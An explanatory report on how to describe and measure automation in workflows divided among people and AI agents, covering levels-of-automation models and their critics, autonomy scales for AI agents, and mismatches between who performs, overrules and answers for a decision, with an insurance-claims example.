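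The division of work can also change from day to day. Kaber (2019), in the lecture slides *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, reports that in a 2018 exchange about levels of automation, Naikar objected that the levels describe who does each task but neglect who else could do it. Naikar proposed diagrams of which agents are able to do which work, so that an organization can use the overlap in their abilities. For example, an insurer might let claims managers act as adjusters when a storm brings in 2,000 claims overnight. A profile of an ordinary day would not show that the insurer can do this, and a second profile for storms would show it only if someone had already planned for them.

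### What levels leave out, according to their critics

David Kaber's lead article, *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018), had started that exchange by examining the assumptions behind models of types and levels. EE World Online lists some of the criticisms the article discusses, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for a system's outcomes and that they address the wrong design question. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber also accepted a more basic problem, which is that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Teamwork and trust may matter too. Kaber still wanted to keep levels and describe them in more detail, partly because designers had no better tool.

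The criticism about responsibility applies to the claims workflow. "Decision selection: adjuster" records who chooses, but a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused would still not know who has to answer for it. Whether the other criticisms matter depends more on what someone wants from the profile. Kaber held that descriptions of levels are of little use in design if nobody can connect them to observed performance. This matters to a designer who hopes to predict how many claims the adjuster will get wrong, but a customer who only wants to know whether a person decides doesn't need that prediction.

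Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich raised a different objection in their 2018 reply, arguing that the way people and machines depend on one another determines performance. They said designers should start from these dependencies instead of from the split of functions. In their method, coactive design, designers work out what each party needs from the others and use the answer to judge what to automate.

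Two insurers with identical profiles can handle claims at different speeds. Suppose that the damage model at both cannot price a water leak without a photograph of the boards under the floor. The first insurer's AI agent is instructed to ask for that photograph in its opening email. At the second, nobody has told the AI agent's developers that the model needs the photograph, so every leak claim goes back to the customer and takes an extra week. Both insurers have high automation of acquisition and analysis, and the same kinds of agent perform them. The profile therefore cannot explain the difference in speed, which comes from what one agent needs from another.

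The split still matters because it determines which dependencies exist. If one surveyor both took the photographs and priced the repair, no instruction would have to pass between two agents. A profile can still be right about who performs what, but the objection shows that it is incomplete and gives a reason to list what each agent needs at every handoff.

Several other contributors to the exchange wanted to keep levels but add to them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Kaber's slides summarize the other responses. Endsley found levels useful but treated them as one factor in a broader model that also covers the interface and how people interact with the automation. Burns combined them with a detailed analysis of what the work demands. Lee wanted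 to analyse the whole network of agents, including their competition for resources, because no automated system works in isolation. Cummings, by contrast, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

Kaber responded by recommending levels of automation for a project's concept stage, to identify workable divisions of functions, and coactive design and network analysis for detailed design and testing. Coactive design needs information about the planned workflow and the agents' abilities, and a profile can supply some of the workflow information. The same order seems sensible for a divided workflow.

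Jamieson and Skraaning go further and would consider dropping levels altogether. They doubt the experimental evidence, and they also cite a report to the FAA on airlines that had defined levels of flight-deck automation as a rigid hierarchy. Several of these airlines gave up the hierarchy because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that researchers could use a separate hierarchy for each stage or function, but they fear that this would only describe one unique situation after another and give designers no general predictions.

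That is a serious drawback for forecasting performance, but an outsider trying to understand one insurer's workflow needs an accurate description of a unique situation.

### Routing, goals and checks

In Jamieson and Skraaning's experience with nuclear power, designers planning how crews would run highly automated plants had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate machine agents or with one that represented them all. They also had to ask whether one crew member or everyone should communicate with the machines. Research on levels of automation offered no useful guidance on either question. Both questions concern how to organize agents, which none of the four stages covers.

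Dumas and colleagues distinguish between who performs an activity and who orchestrates the process. The orchestrator guides the process from start to finish, sets the order of the steps and manages the dependencies between them. A person, a rule-based system or an AI agent can fill either role. For example, a detective may direct an investigation while a rule-based program searches criminal records and an AI system looks for patterns in digital evidence. The detective is still the orchestrator, even if the machines do all the searching.

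Dumas and colleagues' scheme describes who performs an activity in less detail than the four-stage model does. It classes an activity as manual when a person is the main actor, even if a machine fills in the data. An employee who registers an invoice that software has already completed is therefore doing manual work, although a four-stage profile would record the software's contribution. The scheme's advantage is that it shows how activities are orchestrated.

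In the claims workflow, fixed rules pass every file from one agent to the next, so the orchestrator is a rule-based system. Suppose the insurer replaces these rules with an AI agent that reads each new claim and chooses its route. Of 1,000 claims a week, it sends 800 straight to payment and 200 to the adjuster. The table at the start of the example is still correct for those 200. The AI agent decides to pay the other 800, and the adjuster never sees them. A company that published only the original table would mislead customers about how it settles most claims.

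Some workflows have no single orchestrator. Dumas and colleagues describe some arrangements where agents pass work directly to one another, and others where tasks emit signals and agents choose the tasks that suit them. If no agent picks up a difficult claim, the failure can't be assigned to any stage of settling it, because work on the claim hasn't started.

Setting goals also falls outside the stages. The adjuster chooses whether to pay, refuse or investigate a claim, but managers decide whether the department should aim for fast payment or less fraud. Xu and colleagues similarly treat the objective and permissions as part of the task, and the agent as the system that pursues it. If managers halve the time allowed for each claim, the adjuster may stop choosing to investigate, even though every entry in the profile stays the same.

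Some checks on other agents' work belong to a stage, and others are separate tasks. Xu and colleagues distinguish verification from execution and note that a program, a person or an AI model can do the verification, either during the work or afterwards. Timing is a practical way to classify a check. If a senior adjuster reviews the refusal of a claim before it goes out and can reverse it, the review helps determine the outcome and so belongs to the decision stage for that claim. An audit that samples last month's refusals to find patterns is a separate task, because those claims have already ended.

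The four stages also leave out the work of dealing with people. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared tests of AI agents with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. O\*NET sorts work activities into information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. The first three roughly cover the four stages, with analysis and decision both under mental processes. Interacting with others has no counterpart, although Wang and colleagues found that interpersonal skills are used in most jobs. An adjuster who spends 40 minutes explaining a refusal to a distressed customer is doing part of the job, but "action implementation" describes it poorly. Dividing the work also means that colleagues have to coordinate, which a lone operator would not need to do.

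An analyst can still use the model to rate most of these functions by treating each one as a separate reference task. For routing, acquisition is reading the new claim, analysis is estimating how difficult it will be, decision selection is choosing a route, and action implementation is moving the file. The AI orchestrator performs all four, so the profile for routing shows high automation at every stage. An audit can have a profile too. But no profile can reveal a task that the analyst left out, so a description of the insurer's workflow should state who routes the claims, sets the goals and checks the results, alongside the profile for settling one claim.

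## Whether a whole workflow can be given one level

An automation profile has four levels, but a manager, customer or regulator often wants a single number. Whether those levels can be combined into one depends on what kind of numbers they are.

Levels of automation form an ordinal scale, so their numbers show only the order of the levels. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may have lost by a tenth of a second or by a minute. Renumbering the levels loses no information if it keeps their order. If a conclusion changes after such a renumbering, it depends on the choice of numbers rather than on the automation.

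Whole profiles can be only partially ordered. One workflow is more automated than another if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. If each has a higher level than the other at some stage, the levels alone do not determine which is more automated.

### What counts as more automation

Human factors researchers use the term "degree of automation" for an overall ranking of systems as more or less automated. Those who needed such a ranking to combine 18 experiments on very different systems based it on three postulates. With everything else equal:

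1. A higher level is more automation.
2. Automation at a later stage is more automation.
3. As a consequence, higher levels combined with later or additional stages are more automation.

Suppose two insurers each use software at one stage of settling a claim and do everything else by hand. The postulates rank three of the four possible kinds of comparison:

| Difference | Insurer A | Insurer B | More automated |
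|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Analysis, low | Analysis, high | B |
| Stage only | Analysis, high | Decision, high | B |
| Both, in the same direction | Analysis, low | Decision, high | B |
| Both, in opposite directions | Analysis, high | Decision, low | No ranking |

In the last row, insurer A's software estimates the damage and the probability of fraud by itself. Insurer B's staff make both estimates, and its software then offers them a few ways to settle the claim. A's automation is at a higher level, but B's is at a later stage. Ranking them requires knowing how many levels are equivalent to one stage, and therefore measuring the distances between levels and between stages. The researchers who proposed the postulates doubted that anyone had such measurements or could obtain them. They could still rank everything they needed to, because none of their 18 experiments included such a comparison.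 Organizations are more likely to face one, because many of them automate paperwork heavily and decisions lightly.

The postulate about later stages also has a weakness, because it compares "the same level" at two stages, and equal numbers at different stages need not mean equal automation, as on the NASA scale. Often the postulate is unnecessary. An insurer that adds decision software and keeps its analysis software has raised one entry in its profile and lowered none, so it is more automated without any assumption about stages. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly whether rankings built this way can support conclusions about how automation affects performance, workload or situation awareness.

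### Why an average does not work

Consider two workflows with levels from 1 to 10 at each stage, listed from information acquisition to action implementation. P = (9, 9, 2, 2) has nearly full automation of information and little of anything else. Q = (4, 4, 6, 6) has moderate automation throughout. Now relabel the levels so that 2 stays 2, 4 stays 4, 6 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 10. The order is the same as before, but the ranking of the averages reverses:

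| Labels | P | Mean of P | Q | Mean of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (9, 9, 2, 2) | 5.5 | (4, 4, 6, 6) | 5.0 |
| New | (10, 10, 2, 2) | 6.0 | (4, 4, 9, 9) | 6.5 |

Nothing about either workflow has changed. Writing f(n) for the label given to level n shows where the reversal comes from:

mean of P − mean of Q = ½ × [(f(9) − f(6)) − (f(4) − f(2))].

P has the higher average exactly when the gap between levels 6 and 9 is larger than the gap between levels 2 and 4. With the original labels the gaps are 3 and 2, and with the new ones they are 1 and 2. An ordinal scale does not measure the size of gaps, so it cannot justify either result.

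Giving some stages more weight does not solve the problem. With any positive weights, P's average is higher if the labels put level 9 far above the others, and Q's is higher if they put levels 4, 6 and 9 close together and far above level 2.

The highest and lowest entries do better, because they still rank workflows the same way when someone relabels every stage in the same way. But the maximum ranks P higher (9 against 6), while the minimum ranks Q higher (4 against 2). The maximum is useful for checking whether a machine works almost alone at any stage, and the minimum for checking whether every stage has some automation.

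The maximum and minimum also require a scale common to all stages. If the decision and action stages have their own scale, an analyst can relabel 6 as 10 there without changing the earlier stages. Q's maximum is then 10, higher than P's. Similarly, relabelling 4 as 1 at the two information stages gives Q the lower minimum. Save and Feuerberg's taxonomy has separate scales like these, while GALA comes closer to a common scale.

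### Measuring the work instead of the levels

Another approach is to replace levels with a quantity that people can add up. Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998), in *A quatitative measure for degree of automation*, did this with task load, the demand that each task makes or the effect it has. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Degree of Automation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula:

degree of automation = load of the automated tasks / load of all tasks.

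The result runs from 0 to 1. If load has real units, such as minutes, the sums are meaningful and the objection to averaging levels does not apply. Suppose a person would need 20 minutes to collect the documents for a claim, 30 to make the estimates, 15 to decide and 5 to send the money. If software does everything except deciding, the degree of automation is 55/70, or about 0.79.

The difficulty is then choosing which kind of load to measure. In *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015) describe three versions of the measure, which weight a task by its effect on the system's performance, by its mainly physical demands, or by the mental workload people perceive. If an analyst judges that the decision accounts for 55% of the effect on whether the customer receives the right amount, the same claims workflow scores 0.45. Neither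 score is wrong, but a company that published only one would also have to say which weighting it had used.

The measure also treats each task as either manual or automatic. An adjuster's decision would count as manual whether the adjuster chose unaided or accepted the software's recommendation. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst would have to divide the decision into smaller tasks.

In one experiment, such a score only partly predicted mental load, which also depended on whether the score had just dropped. Wei and Wieringa, in *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, had six students control a simulated system of 12 connected parts, each of which could be automatic or manual. The score ranged from 0 to 0.85 and depended on which parts were automatic as well as how many. Participants generally reported less mental load at higher scores. They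 rated their load at 73 when they worked at a score of 0.17 from the start, but it was an estimated 98 just after a simulated failure had cut the score from 0.85 to 0.17.

Haass and colleagues reviewed work citing the 1998 measure and found no scores for systems in real use and only a few for simulations. They suspected this was because the weights took too long to determine. Their own method uses logged actions to calculate the share performed by machines. They tried it on 31 days of records from an electricity distributor in the northeastern United States. After several days of stable, highly automated operation, a snowstorm on the ninth day made the share swing repeatedly between low and high as protective devices isolated faults and operators restored power. A monthly average would not have described either period accurately.

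The logs also lacked the information needed to calculate a level for information acquisition or decision selection. They did not show how long actions took, so Haass and colleagues assigned each action a duration of five minutes. An insurer that used its own logs would face a similar problem, because they would record every reminder email an AI agent sent but not an adjuster's reasoning.

### Cases that take different routes

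In an organization, even a single stage may not have a single level. Suppose the insurer's routing agent, the AI system that chooses a route for each new claim, now sends 9,000 of every 10,000 claims straight to payment and 1,000 to the adjuster. The adjuster decides those 1,000 without a recommendation, which is level 1 on the ten-level scale. Software decides the other 9,000 and the finance clerk learns of the payments afterwards, which is level 7.

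The average level, weighted by claims, is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4. The nearest level is 6, at which the computer gives a person a limited time to object. The insurer handles none of its 10,000 claims that way.

Reporting the share of work on each route avoids this nonsense, but the share depends on the unit. Suppose that each claim has four steps and that machines perform all of them except the adjuster's decisions. The claims that go straight to payment average $600 and would each take a person an hour to settle by hand. The others average $12,600 and would take five hours, of which the adjuster still spends three. The insurer could then report any of these figures:

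| Unit | Automated | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 39,000 | 40,000 | 97.5% |
| Claims, by who decides | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Labour hours | 11,000 | 14,000 | 79% |
| Money claimed, by who decides | $5.4 million | $18 million | 30% |

The share of steps is the easiest measure to manipulate. If the insurer's software designers split document collection into five steps (requesting, receiving, checking, naming and filing), the automated share rises to 98.75% without any change in the work. Labour hours are better for planning staff numbers, although someone has to estimate how long the automated work would have taken by hand. For a customer, the share of claims is the chance that software will decide a typical claim. The share of money matters more to a finance director worried about what a faulty model could cost, and it is low here because the expensive claims go to a person.

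A percentage can use the right unit but the wrong total. The routing agent can pay a claim or pass it on, but it cannot refuse one. A customer who fears that a machine will refuse their claim needs to know what share of refusals are automated. That share is zero, so the 90% figure would alarm them needlessly.

### Single-number scales for AI agents

Researchers proposed autonomy scales for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Most have five or six levels, and several are modeled on the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering standards body. The scales measure different things, so "level 4" on one may have little to do with "level 4" on another.

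Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their example is an agent asked to report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research and calls on the agent for searches and summaries. At level 4, the agent plans and writes the report, stopping only for things like passwords and approvals. At level 5, the user can only read the activity logs and switch the agent off. The model and its tools are the same at every level, which supports their claim that autonomy is partly a design choice and not just a result of ability.

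This works well for one agent with one user. In the claims workflow, the payment system takes requests from the adjuster for some claims and from the routing agent for others. Feng and colleagues count both as users, because they define a user as any person or AI system that makes the initial request. If the payment system needed the routing agent's approval for each large payment, customers who saw "level 4: user as an approver" could easily assume, wrongly, that a person had approved the payments. Feng and colleagues do not propose one level for a group of agents, and they expect a mix of levels to be more useful. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, and a group of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

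Other scales measure what an agent is able to do. Wang and colleagues define autonomy as the most complex class of task that an agent completes with at least a chosen success rate. If k is the number of steps in a task, SR(k) the agent's success rate on tasks of that length and H the required rate, then

autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}.

An agent that succeeds on 85% of five-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks has an autonomy of 5 if H is 80%, and at least 6 if H is 60%. The definition does not require success on shorter tasks, so an agent could earn a 5 while failing at many three-step ones. Wang and colleagues did find that agents had particular trouble with some simpler tasks that involved finding information or coordinating with others. The score would help the insurer see which work an agent could take over, but not which work the insurer has given it. Wang and colleagues also note that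 a system can fully automate a narrow task while only assisting with the wider workflow.

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 416 tests for agents that operate a computer, similarly sorts tasks by how much planning and adaptation they demand of the agent. At level 1 the agent carries out single operations such as clicks, and at level 4 it coordinates work across several applications. A second axis records whether the agent can do this in one setting, such as calendar management, or across many. An agent that keeps asking customers for missing invoices when they send the wrong files might reach level 3, which covers adapting to unexpected events. Its level would be the same whether a person or a program then decided the claim.

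Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, focus on who runs the workflow. On their scale from 0 to 5 for AI systems that manage and analyse data, an agent at level 2 carries out procedures within a sequence that people designed, and one at level 3 designs and runs the sequence under human supervision. The scale therefore covers routing, which a four-stage profile for settling a claim leaves out. But if the insurer replaced its fixed routing rules with an AI agent that still sent every claim to the adjuster, the workflow could move from level 2 to level 3 even though the work on each claim stayed the same.

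*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds five levels from four kinds of authority: carrying out tasks, breaking them into parts, starting them, and changing how people and AI systems collaborate. A single scale can summarize all four only if systems gain them in a fixed order. An AI agent that opens claims by itself after a flood warning and then follows a rigid script can start tasks but cannot break them down, so it may not fit any level. Every single-number scale that combines features designers can choose separately has this weakness. Such a scale has levels for only some combinations of features, so systems with other combinations get a misleading level or none.

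*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and other engineers at ExxonMobil, gives each system two ratings, one from C1 to C5 for what it can do and one from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its supervising agent passes work to specialized agents, each rated C3. The whole system is rated C4 because together the agents can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out. Its level is therefore neither the average nor the maximum of its parts' levels, and an analyst could not have calculated it from them.

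ExxonMobil allows the system to operate only at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Separating ability from permission removes one common confusion, but A3 still covers both actions that a person approves beforehand and actions taken without approval that someone can reverse or contain. An insurer whose adjuster approves every payment could therefore have the same level as one that pays automatically and recovers mistaken payments later.

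### The case for one number

The main argument for a single number is that people will use it. Luo and colleagues point out that companies sell both simple question-answering tools and supposedly autonomous data scientists as "data agents", which gives buyers false expectations and makes it unclear who is accountable when something fails. A shared scale would at least make the claims comparable. Zheng and colleagues wanted levels that lawyers and risk managers could apply alongside engineers, and they warn that people may ignore a complicated scheme or apply it inconsistently. A scheme that people ignore protects customers less than a crude number they understand.

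Rules also need thresholds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the SAE driving levels as evidence that such scales can support regulation and industry practice. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a scheme for evaluating AI in companies, uses an autonomy ladder from A0 to A4 to determine which tests a system needs. Unlike an assistant that only writes text, an agent near the top of the ladder can take wrong actions as well as produce wrong content, so evaluators must check whether it had authorization and whether anyone can undo what it did.

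Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. To find the level, evaluators could run the agent without help and then add more user involvement until it passed a test. This method partly undermines the separation of autonomy from ability, because a weaker agent would need more help and so receive a lower level, even if its designers had intended it to work alone.

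Single scales have a mixed record in industry. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the SAE levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both take over part of the driving. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation, but when its speaker asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

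A regulator can keep much of the simplicity of a single number by applying it to only one stage. "The highest decision level on any route" is a sound measure because it compares levels on one scale and uses only their order. For the claims workflow it is level 7, and adding the share of claims at that level (90%) makes it more informative. A regulator could also set a separate ceiling for each stage, or regulate an outcome directly by requiring a person to decide every refusal. All of these rules are easy to communicate, and none requires averaging the level of a payment system with that of an adjuster.

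### A table by stage and route

For other purposes, an overall level is less useful than a table that lists the agent and level at each stage of each route, along with the share of cases that take that route. Such a table also fits how autonomy varies in practice. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an AI model for mathematics and search, rates the AI systems in its own research and concludes that autonomy is better described for each task than for the workflow as a whole.

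The table below shows the insurer's workflow. As before, the reference task is to settle one home claim, excluding appeals. The adjuster's 1,000 claims are now split into two routes because a human investigator collects more evidence for 200 of them. Decision levels refer to the ten-level scale, and the other stages are marked "high" or "low".

| Stage | Straight to payment: 9,000 claims (90%) | Adjuster, from the file: 800 claims (8%) | Adjuster, after investigation: 200 claims (2%) |
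|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | AI agent; high | AI agent; high | AI agent at first; high. Then investigator; low |
| Information analysis | Statistical model; high | Statistical model; high | Statistical model, run twice; high |
| Decision selection | Routing agent; level 7 for the finance clerk | Adjuster; level 1 | Adjuster; level 1 |
| Action implementation | Payment system; high | Payment system if paid; high. Adjuster if refused; low | Payment system if paid; high. Adjuster if refused; low |

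A single level for the workflow would hide information that the separate rows give customers and auditors. The decision row shows a customer that software decides nine claims in ten, and the action row shows that a refusal always comes from the adjuster. An auditor can see that the statistical model analyses every claim, so a fault in it could affect all 10,000.

The table should state the period it covers, since a storm could change the shares overnight. It also needs a separate line for money if the routes differ in value as much as these do. The table needs a new column for a route only if a different agent performs some stage or a level changes, not if the claims differ only in size or type.

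Two such tables can sometimes be ranked by how automated the workflow is. If the insurer moves 500 of the adjuster's claims to automatic payment next year and changes nothing else, its workflow will be more automated. If it also replaces the AI agent that asks customers for documents with staff who telephone them, one stage will be more automated and another less, so the two years can't be ranked overall.

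## Who performs a stage, who can overrule it and who answers for it

An entry such as "Information analysis: statistical model; high" shows which agent does the work and how automated the work is, but not whether that agent is good at it, who can change the result or who answers for mistakes. In a divided workflow, the work, the skill to do it, the authority to change the result and the responsibility for mistakes can each belong to a different agent, whereas an operator who does a whole job alone usually has all four.

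Suppose the burst pipe also ruined an antique carpet. The insurer's statistical model, trained on claims for ordinary carpets, prices it at $400. A specialist valuer the insurer sometimes hires would have valued it at $7,000, but the insurer didn't ask her. The adjuster can change any estimate in the file, and the head of claims has to answer to the customer and the regulator if the insurer underpays. The valuer therefore has the ability to do this analysis, the model is assigned to do it, the adjuster has the power to change the result, and the head of claims is responsible for it.

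"Authority" can mean being assigned a task or having the power to settle its outcome. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, define it as being required to carry out a task. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, an interview study of workers who use AI systems, give it to whoever issues the decision that matters. The difference matters in practice because a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the workflow (*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, 2026). For example, an AI agent that checks the insurer's files might flag the $400 estimate as odd but be unable to hold the payment.

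A single level on the ten-level scale combines who carries out the chosen option with what a person must do to stop it, and leaves out who answers for the outcome. People who set up AI agents often leave authority and responsibility unclear too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they tend to specify the result they want much more explicitly than who may do what. A user may let an agent gather information but expect to keep the important decisions. Connecting several agents also does not establish who is responsible for each subtask.

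### What a level hides about the person

Engineers use the term "function allocation" for the choice of which agent performs which function. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) describes three linked papers from 2014 by Pritchett, Feigh and Kim as a comprehensive method for evaluating such choices. Pritchett, Feigh and Kim object that scales of automation, including the four-stage model, define their levels by what the machine can do and leave the person whatever remains.

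The group points out that a higher level of automation does not always give the machine more influence on the result. People may routinely override or second-guess a highly automated system, while procedures or regulations may require a person to carry out whatever a low-level system suggests, without using any judgement.

In Lee and colleagues' interviews, a scheduling system that issued instructions had limited effect, while recruiting software that only made recommendations largely determined the team's decisions. A crew member at a multinational chain said the scheduling system assigned staff to work stations. Someone came in to check that they were following it, and they complied for a while before going back to their own arrangements. A recruiting director said the team usually followed the software's recommendations, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why.

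The levels could still accurately describe how designers meant each system to work. But a job applicant who is told that "the software only recommends" does not learn from this whether a person exercised any judgement.

### Counting the work that an allocation creates

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh's *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) and *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) present their method for examining the person's part directly. An analyst lists the functions of the work and the actions within each, then assigns every action to an agent.

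The assignment creates further actions. A pilot who controls the aircraft's speed directly only needs to read and adjust it. If the autopilot controls the speed, the pilot has to give it a target speed, and both then depend on that target being right. The group calls the original actions "taskwork" and the added ones "teamwork". A program then simulates the agents performing all these actions over time, and the analyst measures the result against eight known problems with allocations.

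Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a final report to NASA on work by the same group, applies the method to a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. It compares four ways of dividing the work between a pilot and the aircraft's automation:

- Highly automated: the flight computer receives the air traffic controller's instructions directly and follows them. No airline used this arrangement at the time.
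- Mostly automated: the pilot receives the instructions and programs the flight computer.
- Mixed: the pilot sets targets for altitude and speed, and the flight computer steers the route.
- Mostly manual: the pilot sets targets for heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot holds them.

The team simulated 90 flights with each allocation. Some descents were normal, and others included a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route or a tailwind. The team also varied how actively the pilot monitored the flight and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once. The table gives four of the results, and its figures for pilot actions come from flights with practically no limit on simultaneous tasks.

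| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Functions that belong wholly to one agent | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Pilot actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interrupted procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The first row counts mismatches between authority and responsibility, cases where one agent performs a function and another answers for its outcome. The responsible agent then has to find out what the other has done, check it and perhaps intervene. In the highly automated allocation, for example, the computer receives the controller's instructions and the pilot has to confirm them. The computer also keeps track of the points along the route, and the pilot has to monitor its progress. The pilot doesn't have to make either check in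 the mostly manual allocation.

These counts treat the automation as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, which it controls in all four allocations. The modellers assumed it was certified for these basic tasks. But an airline or a court cannot hold an autopilot accountable. If the pilot remains responsible for these three functions, each count rises by three, to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but even the mostly manual allocation leaves the pilot with three functions to check.

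When the simulated pilots reached their limit on simultaneous tasks, or were attending only to immediate needs, they dropped the checks that mismatches had created. They did so largely because the modellers gave most monitoring a lower priority than other work, though a busy person would plausibly do the same.

The second row of the table shows coherency, or whether an agent's functions form a recognizable job. Allocations tend to become incoherent when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The group arranges the functions in a hierarchy, from the goals of the flight down to detailed tasks, and counts how many belong wholly to one agent. The count is 14 out of 21 in the highly automated allocation and 16 in the mostly manual one.

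The insurer could do the same for "dealing with the customer", a function made up of requesting documents, answering questions and explaining the decision. If the adjuster does all of it, the three tasks and the larger function each belong to one agent, which gives 100%. If an AI agent takes over requesting documents, the larger function is split between two agents, and the figure falls to three out of four, or 75%. The adjuster might then be unable to tell a customer why the AI agent asked for the same invoice twice. The percentage depends on how the analyst draws the hierarchy, so it is useful for comparing ways to divide the same work but not for comparing an insurer with an airline.

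The third problem is that automating half of a job does not necessarily halve the person's workload. The highly automated allocation required fewer pilot actions than the mostly manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed allocation required significantly more actions than either of the more automated ones, because the pilot had to operate one part of the system while monitoring the other.

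The fourth problem is automation that interrupts people during procedures such as checklists. Interruptions were about five times as frequent in the two more manual allocations, apparently because the aircraft exceeded its planned speed more often, which set off an alert. The fifth problem is automation operating outside the conditions it can handle. After a late clearance to descend, the flight computer kept to a preset maximum rate of descent that was usually below what the aircraft could achieve. It could therefore miss an altitude restriction that a pilot with direct control might have met.

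Two more problems concern how people adapt. An allocation may assume that the person always works methodically, although people under pressure sometimes deal only with what is most urgent. It may also make the work unpredictable, which the group measures by the share of actions whose occurrence or timing the person could not foresee. The last of the eight is the whole team's performance, which for this flight meant the engine thrust used, the time taken to land and the number of air traffic restrictions broken.

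According to *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, these measures can conflict. The mostly manual allocation has the fewest mismatches and the most coherent roles, but also the most interruptions, so a designer still has to decide which problem matters most. The results from simulated pilots describe what each allocation would demand of a pilot, but not how well real pilots would cope.

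### Responsibility as a source of work

Ijtsma and colleagues used a later version of the simulation to vary authority and responsibility separately. Their scenario had three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and one controller on the ground. They combined five ways of dividing authority between the crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility. Authority and responsibility matched in only five of the 25 resulting allocations.

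The agents exchanged the most information about the work itself when authority was split fairly evenly between air and ground, because that split required more coordination. The information they exchanged for monitoring depended instead on mismatches between authority and responsibility. When Ijtsma and colleagues added up work and monitoring, the total demand on an agent depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority.

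That result comes partly from the model's rule that the responsible agent must check every mismatched action immediately. Real supervisors often check only a sample, so the finding is best read as an estimate of the burden of complete oversight.

Suppose the insurer's adjusters answer for the 9,000 claims that software pays without them. Checking each payment for two minutes would take 300 hours. Settling those claims by hand would take 9,000 hours, but the checks would still add a tenth to the 3,000 hours that adjusters spend deciding other claims. Adjusters would also need access to the files, the reason for each payment and a way to report errors to the people who maintain the software. A four-stage profile for settling a claim does not include the work of checking payments and reporting errors.

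Joe and colleagues think that function allocation methods mostly consider what individual people and machines can do and neglect how people behave in teams. One of their examples is social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than when they work alone or when others can measure their contribution. If three managers can each stop a doubtful payment, each may leave it to the other two. A list of who can overrule the software would make this arrangement look safer than having one manager in charge.

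### Answering for someone else's decision

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers in the United States, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. They found the clearest mismatches between who made a decision and who had to explain it in banking. The clinicians made the final decision themselves and answered for it. In finance, software approved or denied loans and the bankers told the customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. A loan officer could not tell customers why the software had approved one applicant and denied another in a very similar position. Others said the software gave them little opportunity to consider whether a bankruptcy had followed a medical event or natural disaster.

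Lee and colleagues also argue that the person using an AI system may not be the one who chose its level of autonomy. They treat this as a premise and did not count how many of the workers had a say. It fits the five management cases, where the organization had in every case adopted the system as part of its workflow. It also shows a limit of scales that grade autonomy by the user's role, such as Feng and colleagues'. A banker classed as an "observer" on such a scale may never have agreed to that role, but still has to deal with the customer.

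The study cannot show how common these problems are. Each arrangement also came mainly from one industry, so the bankers' difficulties may have had as much to do with banking as with who made the decision. The bankers were answerable mostly in that they had to explain decisions, while the bank itself might bear the legal responsibility. A description of the workflow should name both who explains a decision and who bears its consequences when they are different.

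Contracts can create similar mismatches. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service for AI tools and found that they make users responsible for an agent's output, no matter how much of the work the agent did alone. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) adds that such terms do not specify how users are supposed to meet this responsibility. For example, a user might approve a change to a program with one click, with nothing to show whether that click counts as checking it.

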